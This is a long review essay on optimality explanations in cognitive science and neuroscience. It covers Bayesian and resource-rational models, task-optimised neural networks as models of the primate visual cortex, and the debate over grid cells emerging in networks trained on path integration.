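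Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied to the criticisms in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. They say that modellers use the optimum to explain behaviour by its function, and are rarely trying to prove that people are optimal. Aerodynamics similarly helps to explain a bird's wing without describing its muscles. Modellers also don't suppose that the brain carries out the full calculation, which would be impossibly long for most realistic problems. For example, an exact calculation of which smell is present would have to consider about 1,000 kinds of receptor together.

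Griffiths and colleagues answer the charge that Bayesian models are too flexible by distinguishing the framework from the models built with it. They argue that a model can be wrong, but the framework, like the theory of evolution, can only be more or less productive. They add that neural network models have just as many adjustable parts, which are harder to see. For instance, people recognise common words faster than rare ones, and recognition time falls roughly with the logarithm of a word's frequency. Some network models include a logarithm simply because it fits. Dennis Norris's Bayesian model instead uses each word's frequency as its prior and derives the effect from that.

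This is a good answer to the claim that Bayesian models are unusually flexible, but researchers still need to check a model's assumptions separately. The functional explanation also needs evidence that selection or learning pushed people towards the optimum. In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis discuss Norris's model and doubt that such explanations always add anything to the observation that people perform nearly optimally.

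Anderson and Schooler's work avoids the worst of these criticisms. They estimated the prior from word counts instead of guessing it, and they had to explain the effects of frequency, recency and spacing with the same three records. The weakness of their explanation is that other processes might produce the same curves.

### Counting the cost of thinking

In 2020, Falk Lieder and Griffiths proposed a more developed approach called resource-rational analysis. A modeller specifies the mental operations a person could use and how much time or effort each one takes. The best method is then the one whose expected benefit exceeds the time or effort it takes by the most. A quick but error-prone method can therefore be the rational choice.

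Suppose a person has to choose between two options, and the evidence gives option A a 70% chance of being right. An ideal reasoner always chooses A. But suppose the person can only imagine possible outcomes one at a time, and each imagined outcome has a 70% chance of favouring A. The person chooses the option that most of the imagined outcomes favour, or guesses if they haven't imagined any.

| Outcomes imagined | Chance of choosing A | Chance of being right |
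|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% |
| No limit | 100% | 70% |

If the effort of imagining each outcome is as bad for a person as losing 5 percentage points of accuracy, the person does best to imagine only one. They will then choose the worse option 30% of the time, which would look irrational to anyone who ignored that effort.

This largely answers Jones and Love's criticism, because the modeller has to say something about mental processes. But it also gives the modeller new freedom. If the penalty for each outcome is 1.5 points, the best number of outcomes is three, and if it is 10 points, guessing is best. A modeller who can pick the penalty after seeing the data can therefore explain several different results, and one who can also change the list of operations can explain many more.

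As with constraints on animals, separate evidence can address this problem. An experimenter could use response times to estimate how much effort it takes to imagine an outcome, and then raise the reward for being right. The model would predict how much more often people should choose A. If the effort estimate had to change every time the reward did, the model would explain little.

### Measuring closeness to an optimum

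Much of this dispute concerns the word "nearly". Wiktor Młynarski and colleagues proposed a way to measure it in 2021. Their method assigns a utility *U*(θ) to every possible setting θ of a system, such as the sensitivity of a neuron. It then assumes that the probability of finding the system at a given setting is

*P*(θ) ∝ *e*^(β*U*(θ))

The number β measures how strongly the system is optimised. If β is zero, all settings are equally probable. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the settings with the highest utility. For example, if the three possible settings have utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, their probabilities when β is 10 are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%.

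Researchers can estimate β from data and test whether a value above zero explains the data better than zero does. The test takes into account how well other settings would score, so a score within 1% of the maximum is weak evidence of optimisation if most settings score about as well, but strong evidence if hardly any do. The same formula can help estimate a system's settings when data are scarce, by giving more weight to the useful ones.

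The estimate still depends on the chosen utility and on the settings researchers count as possible. Adding thousands of useless settings would make almost any working system look highly optimised. For forgetting, the setting could be the exponent of the curve, and the utility could be the value of the memories retrieved minus a penalty for searching. Researchers would have to justify the range of exponents a brain could have before β meant much.

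## Networks trained to recognise objects as models of the visual cortex

Anderson and Schooler could calculate which memories a person should find easiest to retrieve, but nobody can calculate the best way to recognise a chair. The image a chair casts on the eye changes with its angle, position and lighting, and no known equation identifies what all those images share. Neuroscientists therefore optimise a neural network until it recognises objects well, then compare its inner workings with those of a brain. A network trained this way, on the task alone and without brain data, is called task-optimised.

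Most of this work concerns the ventral stream, a chain of areas in the primate brain that supports object recognition. Signals from the eyes reach area V1, where neurons respond to edges at particular angles. The signals then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where the pattern of activity is enough to identify an object across many positions and viewing angles. Until 2014, neuroscientists had fairly good models of V1 but poor ones of V4 and IT.

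### Predicting the responses of monkey neurons

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded neural activity at 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, including animals, chairs and faces, for a tenth of a second each. Each object appeared on a randomly chosen background, so the background gave no clue to what the object was.

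The researchers tested thousands of small convolutional networks on the same images. Convolutional networks apply the same filters to every part of an image. These networks differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the region each unit covered. Those that classified the objects better also tended to predict IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among about 2,000 networks with random settings, and 0.78 among about 2,000 found by a search for good classifiers. The best classifiers predicted IT responses as accurately as networks found by a search for good predictors of IT.

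Yamins and colleagues then searched for a larger network that could match human performance, using a separate set of images with different objects and backgrounds. The resulting network had four layers. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer predicted 51.7% in V4, compared with 34.1% for the best of the other models. The search used no recordings from either area. It also scored the network only on its final answers, which makes the third layer's match with V4 more surprising than the top layer's match with IT.

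### What the regression shows

These percentages come from linear regression. For each recording site, the researchers looked for the weights *w* that best predicted its response from the outputs *m* of the units in one layer:

predicted response = *b* + *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + …

The researchers chose the weights using some of the images and tested the predictions on others. Neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same image, and no model can predict this noise, so they corrected for it. For example, if noise caused half of a site's variance and the network predicted 24% of the total, the site's score would be 48%. The published figures are medians across sites.

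A high score on new images shows that a weighted sum of the layer's outputs can closely predict a site's responses. It doesn't show that any single unit behaves like a neuron. Suppose one layer has two units with outputs *m*₁ and *m*₂, and another has two units with outputs *m*₁ + *m*₂ and *m*₁ − *m*₂. An ordinary regression makes identical predictions from both layers, so we can't use it to determine which is closer to the brain's arrangement. It can also give a weight of zero to any unit without a counterpart in the brain, so computing things that the brain does not lowers a network's score very little.

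The network captures something about IT and V4 beyond the categories of the objects. Yamins and colleagues tested whether it matched these areas only because the network and the monkey are both good at telling categories apart. They calculated how well a hypothetical model that knew every object's category would predict neural responses. This model predicted responses in IT much less well than the network did, and responses in V4 hardly at all.

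Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to an explanation. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, describes the common complaint that such models replace one black box with another. A network may predict a neuron's responses without revealing which features of an image cause them. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, think the general question is badly posed, and that modellers should say which features of the network they attribute to the brain. For instance, nobody thinks the number of units in a layer matches the number of neurons in a brain area.

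Many modellers take the order of a network's layers to match the order of areas in the brain, but the evidence is mixed. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares networks trained on many visual tasks. In most of them, the layer that best predicted V4 came after the layer that best predicted V1, as the order of the areas in the brain would suggest. In an untrained network and in networks trained on a few tasks, such as solving jigsaws, the same layer was best for both. The match in order therefore depends on training as well as architecture. But Colaço and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Sexton and Love translated brain activity into network activity. Even activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when they matched it to a high layer.

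### Why hard tasks might have few solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, attribute the resemblance between these networks and the visual cortex to the difficulty of the task. They define task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. Many networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort photographs into 1,000 categories. If only a few kinds of system can recognise objects as well as a primate does, then a network and a brain that both do so are likely to be similar. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle, because the number of solutions goes down as the difficulty goes up.

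Based on this principle, Cao and Yamins recommend starting with a hard, realistic task, although experimenters normally start with the simplest version. A simple task has too many solutions that are unlike the brain's. They also recommend using networks only just large enough for the task, since a larger network could do it in more ways.

Cao and Yamins support the argument by comparing it with the discovery of the structure of DNA. James Watson and Francis Crick's model implied a particular pattern of spots on an X-ray photograph, and a very different molecule would probably not have produced that pattern. Similarly, there are vastly more ways to be wrong about the responses of V4 and IT than to be right, so they think it would be almost miraculous for a network to predict those responses without sharing something important with the brain. Untrained networks, earlier models and layers matched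 to the wrong area all predicted them less accurately.

There is some direct evidence that the difficulty of the training task affects how well a network fits the brain. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks and compared them with recordings from macaques. Training on large sets of varied photographs improved the fit, while training on handwritten digits made almost no difference.

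Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is true by definition, and it is weaker than it looks. A small set of solutions can still contain very different ones. Playing chess well is hard, but the computer Deep Blue is generally thought to have done it quite differently from human champions. The brain and the network may also have different tasks. A monkey has to identify objects, judge their distance, follow them as they move and reach for them. If its visual system evolved for all of this together, its task was harder than the network's. By Cao and Yamins's definition, the monkey's brain is then one of the solutions to the network's task, but the network could be any of the others.

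Cao and Yamins call their approach a kind of methodological adaptationism. They treat training as a rough counterpart of evolution and learning (Hasson and colleagues draw a similar parallel), and they accept that a network will be a poor guide to any brain feature that is an accident of history. Researchers can use the approach to decide where to look, but they still have to check each case.

### Upside-down faces

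Researchers can train networks on different tasks and see which networks acquire a particular human characteristic. *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains* (Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs, 2023) recommends this method for finding out why brains work as they do. If a characteristic appears in networks trained for one task but not in similar networks trained for another, optimisation for the first task may explain it.

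In the face inversion effect, people are much worse at recognising faces when they are upside down. *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tian, Xie and colleagues, 2022) notes that the loss is disproportionately large compared with other objects. One hypothesis is that the brain has a special mechanism for upright faces and processes inverted ones as ordinary objects.

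Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks* that many classic characteristics of human face perception appear in networks trained to identify people. Dobs's networks needed both experience of faces and training in identifying them to show these characteristics, according to *The development of categorical object representations*, a symposium summary from the Vision Sciences Society.

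Two further experiments suggest that the inversion effect has little to do with faces themselves. Dobs and colleagues trained a network to tell cars apart, and it did worse on upside-down cars than on upright ones. They also trained networks only on inverted faces, and these did better on inverted faces than on upright ones. It seems that any network trained to make fine distinctions between similar things in one orientation will do badly when those things are turned upside down. If human brains work the same way, the effect doesn't require a mechanism that evolved specifically for faces.

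Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, examined how the effect develops. They trained 1,224 networks of the same design on upright photographs of white adults, varying the number of people from 2 to 1,000 and the number of photographs of each person from 1 to 300. The networks then judged whether two new photographs showed the same person. As training increased, performance on upright faces kept improving, while performance on inverted faces levelled off at a low level. Children show much the same pattern as they grow up.

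With more training photographs, the networks also became relatively worse at faces unlike those they had trained on. Guy and colleagues measured performance by the probability that a network would rate two random photographs of the same person as more alike than two random photographs of different people. With fewer than 10 training photographs, this probability was only 0.016 higher for white faces than for Asian faces, a difference that could have been due to chance. With 10,000 or more, it was 0.175 higher.

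These experiments show that experience is sufficient to produce the effects in a network, but the effects might have other causes as well in human brains. Newborn babies, for instance, already prefer looking at upright faces. Still, the human evidence suggests that experience matters a great deal. Guy and colleagues cite a man born with his head upside down who recognises inverted faces better than upright ones, as did the networks trained on inverted faces.

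### Was the task what the brain was optimised for?

In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko argues that researchers compare training with evolution too readily. A task-optimised network is likely to work the way a brain does only if the brain was also optimised for that specific task. Brains can do many things they weren't specifically optimised to do.

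Some behaviours are side effects. Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who has never seen a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat, and designs a radiator to explain how. The radiator emits heat just as well, and both objects warm up when connected to electricity, so measurements of the two will correlate. But the bulb produces heat by passing electricity through a thin wire inside glass, a design that makes sense only because bulbs are for giving light. Someone designing a device only to produce heat would have no reason to build it that way. Elber-Dorozko thinks a network trained only to play chess is likely to be like the radiator, because human chess players rely on abilities that evolved for other purposes.

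Other tasks are too narrow. Telling zebras from tigers probably helped our ancestors to survive, but they didn't evolve a separate ability to do it. A network trained only on this task could treat anything black and white as a zebra. People can't rely on this rule, because they also have to tell zebras from chessboards and pedestrian crossings.

Unnatural training examples cause a similar problem. Yamins and colleagues put objects on unrelated backgrounds so that a network couldn't use the background as a clue. But animals usually see objects where they would expect to find them, so the background is a useful clue. The ability to recognise a chair floating in front of an unrelated scene is probably a side effect of recognising objects in ordinary scenes. Even natural photographs are static, whereas an animal moves around and looks for information that helps it to act.

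The face inversion experiments stand up to this objection fairly well. Poor recognition of inverted faces is a side effect, like the heat of the light bulb, since there is no obvious reason for evolution or learning to favour it. Researchers trained the networks to identify upright faces, which is a plausible function of human face recognition, and poor recognition of inverted faces emerged without being a training goal. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) uses the same strategy to study why people see faces in inanimate objects. Gupta and Dobs trained networks on several combinations of face and object tasks to test whether this tendency results from optimising a visual system for both.

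Supporters of task-optimised networks could answer that successful prediction of neural activity shows that the task was the right one. Elber-Dorozko replies that almost any two systems that process the same inputs will have correlated activity, and that a standard test rules out only that they are completely unrelated. She cites a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running three video games. They found transistors that seemed specific to *Donkey Kong*, although engineers don't design microprocessors that way. Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein also built a model of decision-making that did not represent the values of different actions, yet standard analyses detected such values in it.

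This is a strong reply to anyone who relies only on a correlation being above zero. It is less effective against Yamins and colleagues, whose network predicted responses to new images nearly twice as well as the best rival. But such a comparison only ranks existing models, and the best of them may be far from the truth. Elber-Dorozko accepts that a network that predicted 99% of the variance would be strong evidence about what the brain was optimised for, whereas the network of Yamins and colleagues predicted only 48.5%.

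She also suggests the more modest claim that the network models only the first rapid sweep of signals through the ventral stream when an animal glimpses an object. This claim fits the 2014 experiment much better than one about vision in general, because the monkeys saw each image for 100 milliseconds and the researchers counted nerve impulses only from 70 to 170 milliseconds after it appeared. It remains unclear whether evolution or learning optimised that first sweep separately from the rest of vision.

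### More accurate networks and the brain

In 2014, it was reasonable to expect that networks would predict the brain better as they became better at recognising objects. Gokce and Schrimpf's results suggest that this is true only up to a point. Their scores are correlations between predictions and measurements, scaled so that 1 is the highest score attainable. If *C* is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the fit to neural activity across V1, V2, V4 and IT approximately follows

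*S* = 0.48 − 0.55 × *C*^(−0.16)

The correlation across four visual areas levels off at 0.48, however much computation goes into training. Its similarity to the 2014 figure of 48.5% is a coincidence, because that figure is a share of variance in one area. Scores depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT, using a single network trained to classify objects.

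Gokce and Schrimpf also compared the mistakes that networks and primates make when they classify objects. Here the fit keeps improving:

*S* = 1 − 1.4 × *C*^(−0.06)

In principle, the score approaches perfection as computation increases, but halving the remaining gap takes roughly 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their formulas may not hold beyond the sizes they tested, so this mathematical limit is not a reliable forecast.

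Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues concluded in 2023 that more accurate networks can fit IT worse. Gokce and Schrimpf cite this work as consistent with their own finding that the fit levels off. Levelling off is different from declining, though, and the kind of formula they used can't represent a decline. When they compared accuracy with neural fit directly, the fit also levelled off. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of networks, since Gokce and Schrimpf trained all of theirs under controlled conditions. On either account, the strong relationship between accuracy and neural fit found in 2014 no longer holds among the most accurate networks.

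Networks also differ from people in ways that a score for typical mistakes can miss. In 2023 Jeffrey Bowers, who had criticised Bayesian models with Davis, published a list of such differences with other colleagues. In one well-known example, many networks rely on texture where people rely on shape, so they may classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues also proposed that natural selection shaped the ventral stream for more than accurate classification.

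Defenders have two main replies. Colaço and colleagues point out that a mismatch counts against a particular network as an explanation of a particular behaviour, not against neural networks in general. This is right, but it also means that a success with one behaviour doesn't support networks in general. Cao and Yamins say we should expect differences, because the networks' tasks and resources are only roughly like those of primates. The danger is that researchers will then treat a match as evidence of a shared task, but a mismatch only as evidence that the task needs adjusting. Biologists face the same temptation when they add a constraint after a prediction has failed. To avoid it, researchers would have to say in advance which change to the training should remove a mismatch, and then make that change.

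Some convolutional networks fit neural data fairly well before any training, so part of the match comes from their architecture rather than from optimisation. Training improves the fit most in IT and least in V1 and V2, so an explanation based on the task is more convincing for later visual areas than for early ones.

A good fit also does not reveal which task the brain was optimised for. Gokce and Schrimpf trained some networks on unlabelled photographs. These networks only had to produce similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph, and their neural fit levelled off in much the same way as that of networks trained to classify objects. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction*, published in 2026, describes a network trained to predict its next visual input. The network reproduced several properties of the visual cortex, including sensitivity to motion in areas outside the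 ventral stream, and matched recordings from mice better than the alternatives tested.

Gokce and Schrimpf suggest several ways to get past the limit of 0.48, including architectures closer to the brain's and training on brain recordings. Training on recordings might well improve predictions, but it would weaken the argument from a shared task, because the network's resemblance to the brain would then come partly from copying it.

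## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

A network can resemble a brain because researchers trained it on brain recordings, or because of less visible choices they made, such as the format they required for its output. Neuroscientists have argued about such choices since 2022 in research on grid cells, which fire in an unusually regular pattern.

As a rat walks around a box, a grid cell fires whenever the animal reaches one of a set of evenly spaced points. *Network mechanisms of grid cells* (Moser, Moser and Roudi, 2014) describes these points as a triangular array covering all the space available to the animal. Each point has six nearest neighbours, so researchers also call the pattern hexagonal. Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires at one or several locations with no regular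 pattern. Grid cells form groups called modules. Within a module, the cells' arrays have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another, so together they cover the floor. A rat has a handful of modules with different spacings.

Grid cells probably help with path integration, which is keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Burak and Fiete (2008), in *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells*, note that foraging rodents can return home in a roughly straight line even without outside cues. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, cite an experiment in which removing one type of receptor from mice disrupted their grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration. The arrangement of cells in a module also suits the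 task. If one cell is active and the animal moves 10 cm north, the next cell to fire is the one whose lattice lies 10 cm further north, wherever in the box the animal started.

### Covering space with few neurons

Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, used a classical optimality model to explain the spacings. Their currency is the number of neurons, to be minimised, and their strategy set is modules of cells that fire on regular lattices. The animal has to locate itself with a given precision within a given range, and they assume that the largest spacing roughly equals that range.

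For example, suppose an animal on an 8-metre track needs to know its position to the nearest metre. Eight place cells could do this, each covering one metre. Six grid cells could also do it, in three pairs. The first pair distinguishes the left half of the track from the right half, the second distinguishes the two quarters within each half, and the third distinguishes the two metres within each quarter.

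To find the best arrangement in general, suppose module *i* has spacing λᵢ and firing fields of width *l*ᵢ. If *d* cells respond at every point on the track, the module needs *d*λᵢ/*l*ᵢ cells. The next finer module must not repeat within one of these fields, or the cells' activity would match two possible positions. Its spacing λᵢ₊₁ must therefore be at least *l*ᵢ, and making the two equal requires the fewest cells. Module *i* then needs *dr*ᵢ cells, where *r*ᵢ = λᵢ/λᵢ₊₁.

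Multiplying all the ratios together gives the resolution *R*, the number of positions the animal can distinguish, which its needs determine. When the product of several numbers is fixed, their sum is smallest if they are all equal. With a common ratio *r*, the animal needs ln *R*/ln *r* modules, and the total number of cells is

*N* = *d* · *r* · ln *R* / ln *r*

This is smallest when ln *r* = 1, so *r* = *e*, about 2.72. On a floor, each module has to cover an area, so *r*² replaces *r* and the best ratio is √*e*, about 1.65. The best lattice is triangular because it packs circular fields most densely without overlap.

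This calculation assumes that the brain uses only the most active cell in each module. Wei and colleagues also considered a brain that combines the responses of all the cells in the statistically best way. Large ratios are then riskier, because weak evidence for wrong locations adds up across modules, and the best ratio falls to about 1.44.

Wei and colleagues compared these predictions with two sets of measurements from rats. In the smaller set, six ratios had a mean of 1.64 and a standard deviation of 0.09. In the larger set, 24 ratios had a mean of 1.42 and a standard deviation of 0.17. Each mean is very close to one of the two predictions, but the theory does not determine which prediction the data should match.

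As with the dung flies, values near the optimum do almost as well. The table uses the formula for the most active cell to show how much less efficient other ratios are on a floor.

| Ratio between spacings | Extra neurons needed |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 45% |
| 1.42 | 6% |
| 1.65 | 0% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 51% |

The theory is thus much better at explaining why the ratio is not 1.2 or 3 than at explaining any exact value. Part of the match is also with a number that was already known, since the smaller data set dates from 2007 and an early version of the theory appeared in *The Sense of Place* in 2013.

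Mice that lack a particular gene have grids with wider spacings than those of ordinary mice, but the ratio of spacing to field width is similar, at 1.66 in these mice and 1.63 in ordinary ones. The simplest version of the model predicts 1.65 for both. But Wei and colleagues point out that this prediction, unlike the one for the ratio between modules, depends on details of how the brain reads the cells.

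### Three networks and what they had to output

Wei and colleagues assumed that cells fire on lattices and worked out the best ones. Researchers who train networks hope that the lattices will appear without anyone assuming them. They use recurrent neural networks, which feed their units' activity back in at the next moment and can therefore keep a running estimate of position. If *g*(*t*) is the activity of the units at time *t* and *a*(*t*) is the animal's velocity, a standard network follows the rule

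*g*(*t* + 1) = σ(*Wg*(*t*) + *Ia*(*t*) + *b*)

Here *W*, *I* and *b* are numbers that training adjusts, and σ is a fixed function. The network receives a starting position and a series of velocities, and is trained to report the correct position at each step. Researchers then map where in the simulated box each unit is active.

A network can output its position in several ways. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, had their network output two coordinates, *x* and *y*. Andrea Banino and colleagues (2018) had theirs output the activity of simulated place cells. Each cell was most active at one location, and its activity fell off around that point along a Gaussian curve. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, used simulated place cells with a different profile, a narrow bump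 minus a wider one, which made each cell active at its centre and suppressed in a ring around it.

| Network | Output | Units that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Cueva and Wei | *x* and *y* coordinates | Bands, and lattices that were often square |
| Banino and colleagues | Place cells with a simple bump | Roughly grid-like |
| Sorscher and colleagues | Place cells with a suppressed ring | Triangular lattices |

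Sorscher and colleagues also explained their result mathematically. Any pattern across a floor is a sum of waves, some wide and some narrow, and the units tend to learn the waves that contribute most to the required outputs. With simple bumps as outputs, the widest waves contribute most, and these don't repeat within the box. Subtracting a wider bump from each one removes those waves, so waves of one intermediate width contribute most. Three such waves crossing at 60° produce a triangular lattice. If the units, like real neurons, can't have negative activity, this combination works better than one that produces a square lattice.

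### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often a network that learns path integration also develops grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated box 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, the training method, the form of the output and other settings. They counted a network as having learned the task if its estimate of position was off by less than 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for triangular symmetry. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have made grids more common.

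Most of the networks learned the task, but few had even one grid-like unit. Whether grids appeared depended mostly on the form of the output. Networks trained to output *x* and *y* coordinates, a distance and an angle, or simple bumps of activity did not develop grids. Schaeffer and colleagues add that Banino's design lost its grids without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training.

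Subtracting a wider bump was not enough by itself to produce grids. The papers by Sorscher and colleagues described two bumps of equal height, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published code scaled the bumps so that each had the same total across all the simulated place cells. A bump twice as wide covers four times the area, so at equal height it subtracts far too much, and the widest waves dominate again. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on bumps of equal height, they found no grids.

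They then varied the heights within the range where most networks should form lattices according to Sorscher's theory. Only one of 1,086 runs did as well as networks using the scaled bumps. Two other runs with the same settings as that one, but different random starting weights, did badly.

The successful networks differed from brains in two further ways. Almost every network with grids had only one module, and a programmer could give it almost any spacing by choosing the width of the simulated place cells. Real place cells, unlike the simulated ones, vary in size and often fire in several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated cells this variety, the networks tracked position just as well but had no grid cells.

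However, other researchers had reported that networks of this kind predict activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as activity in other mice does. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that these scores may mainly reflect how varied a network's activity is. Like the comparisons with the visual cortex, this one uses linear regression, which has more independent predictors to combine when the units' activity is more varied. Across several architectures, networks with more varied activity did get higher scores. Schaeffer and colleagues call this preliminary, but it is a good reason not to treat a high score as evidence of grid cells.

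### The dispute and what it left standing

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied within months in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argue that grid cells emerge robustly when their theory predicts them, and not otherwise. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that they had been disputing the claim that path integration generically produces grid cells. In their view, researchers who got grid cells had put them in by means unrelated to path integration.

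The two sides disagree about how reliable Sorscher's theory is, and the single success in 1,086 runs counts against its stronger versions. They disagree less than they seem to about whether training a network on path integration is enough to produce grid cells. Sorscher's theory implies that it isn't, because the theory predicts when path-integrating networks should not develop them.

Dorrell and Whittington, who reviewed the dispute, think that sensitivity to settings does not rule out the theory, because the brain might have the right settings. They are more troubled that the theory needs place cells with a suppressed ring around a central bump of activity. Nobody has observed such cells, and simple bumps fit recorded place cells better.

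They also describe a comparison that separates the effects of the task from those of the output. Yedidyah Dordek and colleagues had shown that the best compressed description of ringed place cells contains triangular lattices when negative values are not allowed, even though the calculation involves no movement. But these lattices fall into two groups, tilted 30° from each other, whereas those of cells in a real module line up. When researchers train a network on the same outputs and also require path integration, its lattices line up too. In these models, the output and the ban on negative activity explain why the lattices are triangular, and path integration explains why they are aligned.

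Later researchers looked for conditions that don't depend on ringed place cells. One popular addition is a training objective that makes the difference in the network's activity between nearby positions proportional to the distance between them. *Hexagons all the way down* describes the link between grids and path integration in early models as weak, and reports that adding this objective gave better grids, with 100% of the cells grid-like in one case. But the objective is also a modelling choice that needs a biological justification.

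Dorrell and Whittington calculated which code for position is best under different combinations of conditions, always with non-negative activity of fixed total strength. One condition is whether the score for separating positions is linear or non-linear. A linear score keeps rising as the code further separates positions that are already easy to tell apart. A non-linear score stops rising once positions are far enough apart, so it increases more when the code separates positions that are still confusable. This favours codes that identify each position by a combination of cells. With *N* cells that are either on or off, combinations can label up to 2^*N* positions, whereas giving each position its own cell can label only *N*.

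| Neurons | Score | Path integration required? | Best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Either | Either | Place cells |
| Scarce | Linear | No | Place cells |
| Scarce | Linear | Yes | One module of grid cells |
| Scarce | Non-linear | No | Place cells with several scattered fields |
| Scarce | Non-linear | Yes | Several modules of grid cells |

Only the last row matches the grid cells found in rats. In this scheme, grids require both path integration and a limited number of neurons, and several modules also require a non-linear score. In 2023, Schaeffer and Fiete, who had criticised the earlier networks, obtained several modules by training a network with a similar non-linear score and several other objectives.

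Grids have also appeared in networks without simulated place cells as outputs. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a network trained to predict an animal's next sensations from its movements and distorted versions of its earlier sensations. Each unit either excites or inhibits the others, but not both, like most real neurons. The network developed both grid-like and place-like units. This avoids the objection that the chosen outputs build in the grid pattern, but the result still depends on the network's settings, because place-like units dominate in some conditions.

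A network that develops grid cells may not use them as the brain does. Several groups have found that standard networks with grid cells track position mainly with other units, whose activity forms parallel bands, and can still track position without their grid cells. In a 2025 analysis, Tianhao Chu and colleagues explain that the network splits movement across the floor into movement along two lines. The band units track position along each line, and the grids form from the bands because the required output favours grids. In the brain, by contrast, some cells fire in a grid pattern and also respond to the direction of movement, and their estimated connections match a circuit that shifts activity from one grid cell to the next. Dorrell and Whittington regard this difference in mechanism as unresolved.

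### One task with many solutions

Cao and Yamins argued that a hard task has few solutions, which should force networks and brains to converge. Path integration isn't trivial, but it evidently has many solutions. A network can do it accurately with grids, with bands or with units that have no obvious pattern, so the task can't explain why a rat has grids. The explanation has to be whatever rules out the alternatives, which could be a shortage of neurons, a ban on negative activity or the form of the output.

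The proportion of networks with grids depends on how many settings of each kind the researchers tried. A brain is not a random choice from those settings, so the proportion is not the probability that evolution would produce grids. Comparisons that change only one thing are better evidence. Changing the output while keeping the task the same can remove the grids, so in those networks the presence of grids depends on the output.

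Inferring the objective from the solution is also unreliable, because different objectives can have the same solution. Papadimitriou (2016), in *On the optimality of grid cells*, looked for cells that are as sensitive as possible to small movements. With some added assumptions, the best cells in two dimensions have a grid-like pattern, although the proof doesn't directly show that the pattern is triangular. *Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing* derives a triangular lattice from the assumption that grid cells encode an animal's trajectory, and its reviewers asked readers to treat that premise as a chosen assumption. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report grid-like behaviour in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. This is weak evidence, because tests for grids can be too lenient. Sorscher and colleagues found that Banino's hexagonal patterns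 were indistinguishable from smoothed random noise.

Schaeffer and colleagues still expect trained networks to reveal something about brains. Any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs must represent round red objects in some way, so we can safely predict that a brain does too. Predicting how that representation is spread across individual neurons is much riskier. In a brain, this may depend on energy costs, the number of cells and accidents of evolution. Similar factors matter in a network, but they are specific to its training objective and the accidents of gradient descent.

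They contrast the trained networks with older models whose connections were set by hand, such as Burak and Fiete's. These models predicted that two grid cells that fire together in one environment will keep the same relationship in other environments and in different states of the animal. Later recordings, including some made during sleep, confirmed this. The comparison favours Fiete's own work, but the point is fair. The older models produced a new prediction because they described a mechanism, without any claim that grids are optimal.

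### Does the economy argument do better?

The calculation by Wei and colleagues has two advantages over the trained networks. Its assumptions are explicit, so critics can change them one at a time. It also has a single best answer within its strategy set, so the ratio does not depend on a random starting point.

But the strategy set in Wei's model already contains the lattices. The model explains why grids should be triangular and how their spacings should be related if the brain uses grids, but not why the brain uses them. Dorrell and Whittington's table suggests that economy alone would favour place cells with scattered fields. Lattices are rather wasteful because all the cells in a module fail to distinguish the same sets of points. In their account, the brain uses lattices despite this waste because they make path integration easy, and Wei's model does not include path integration.
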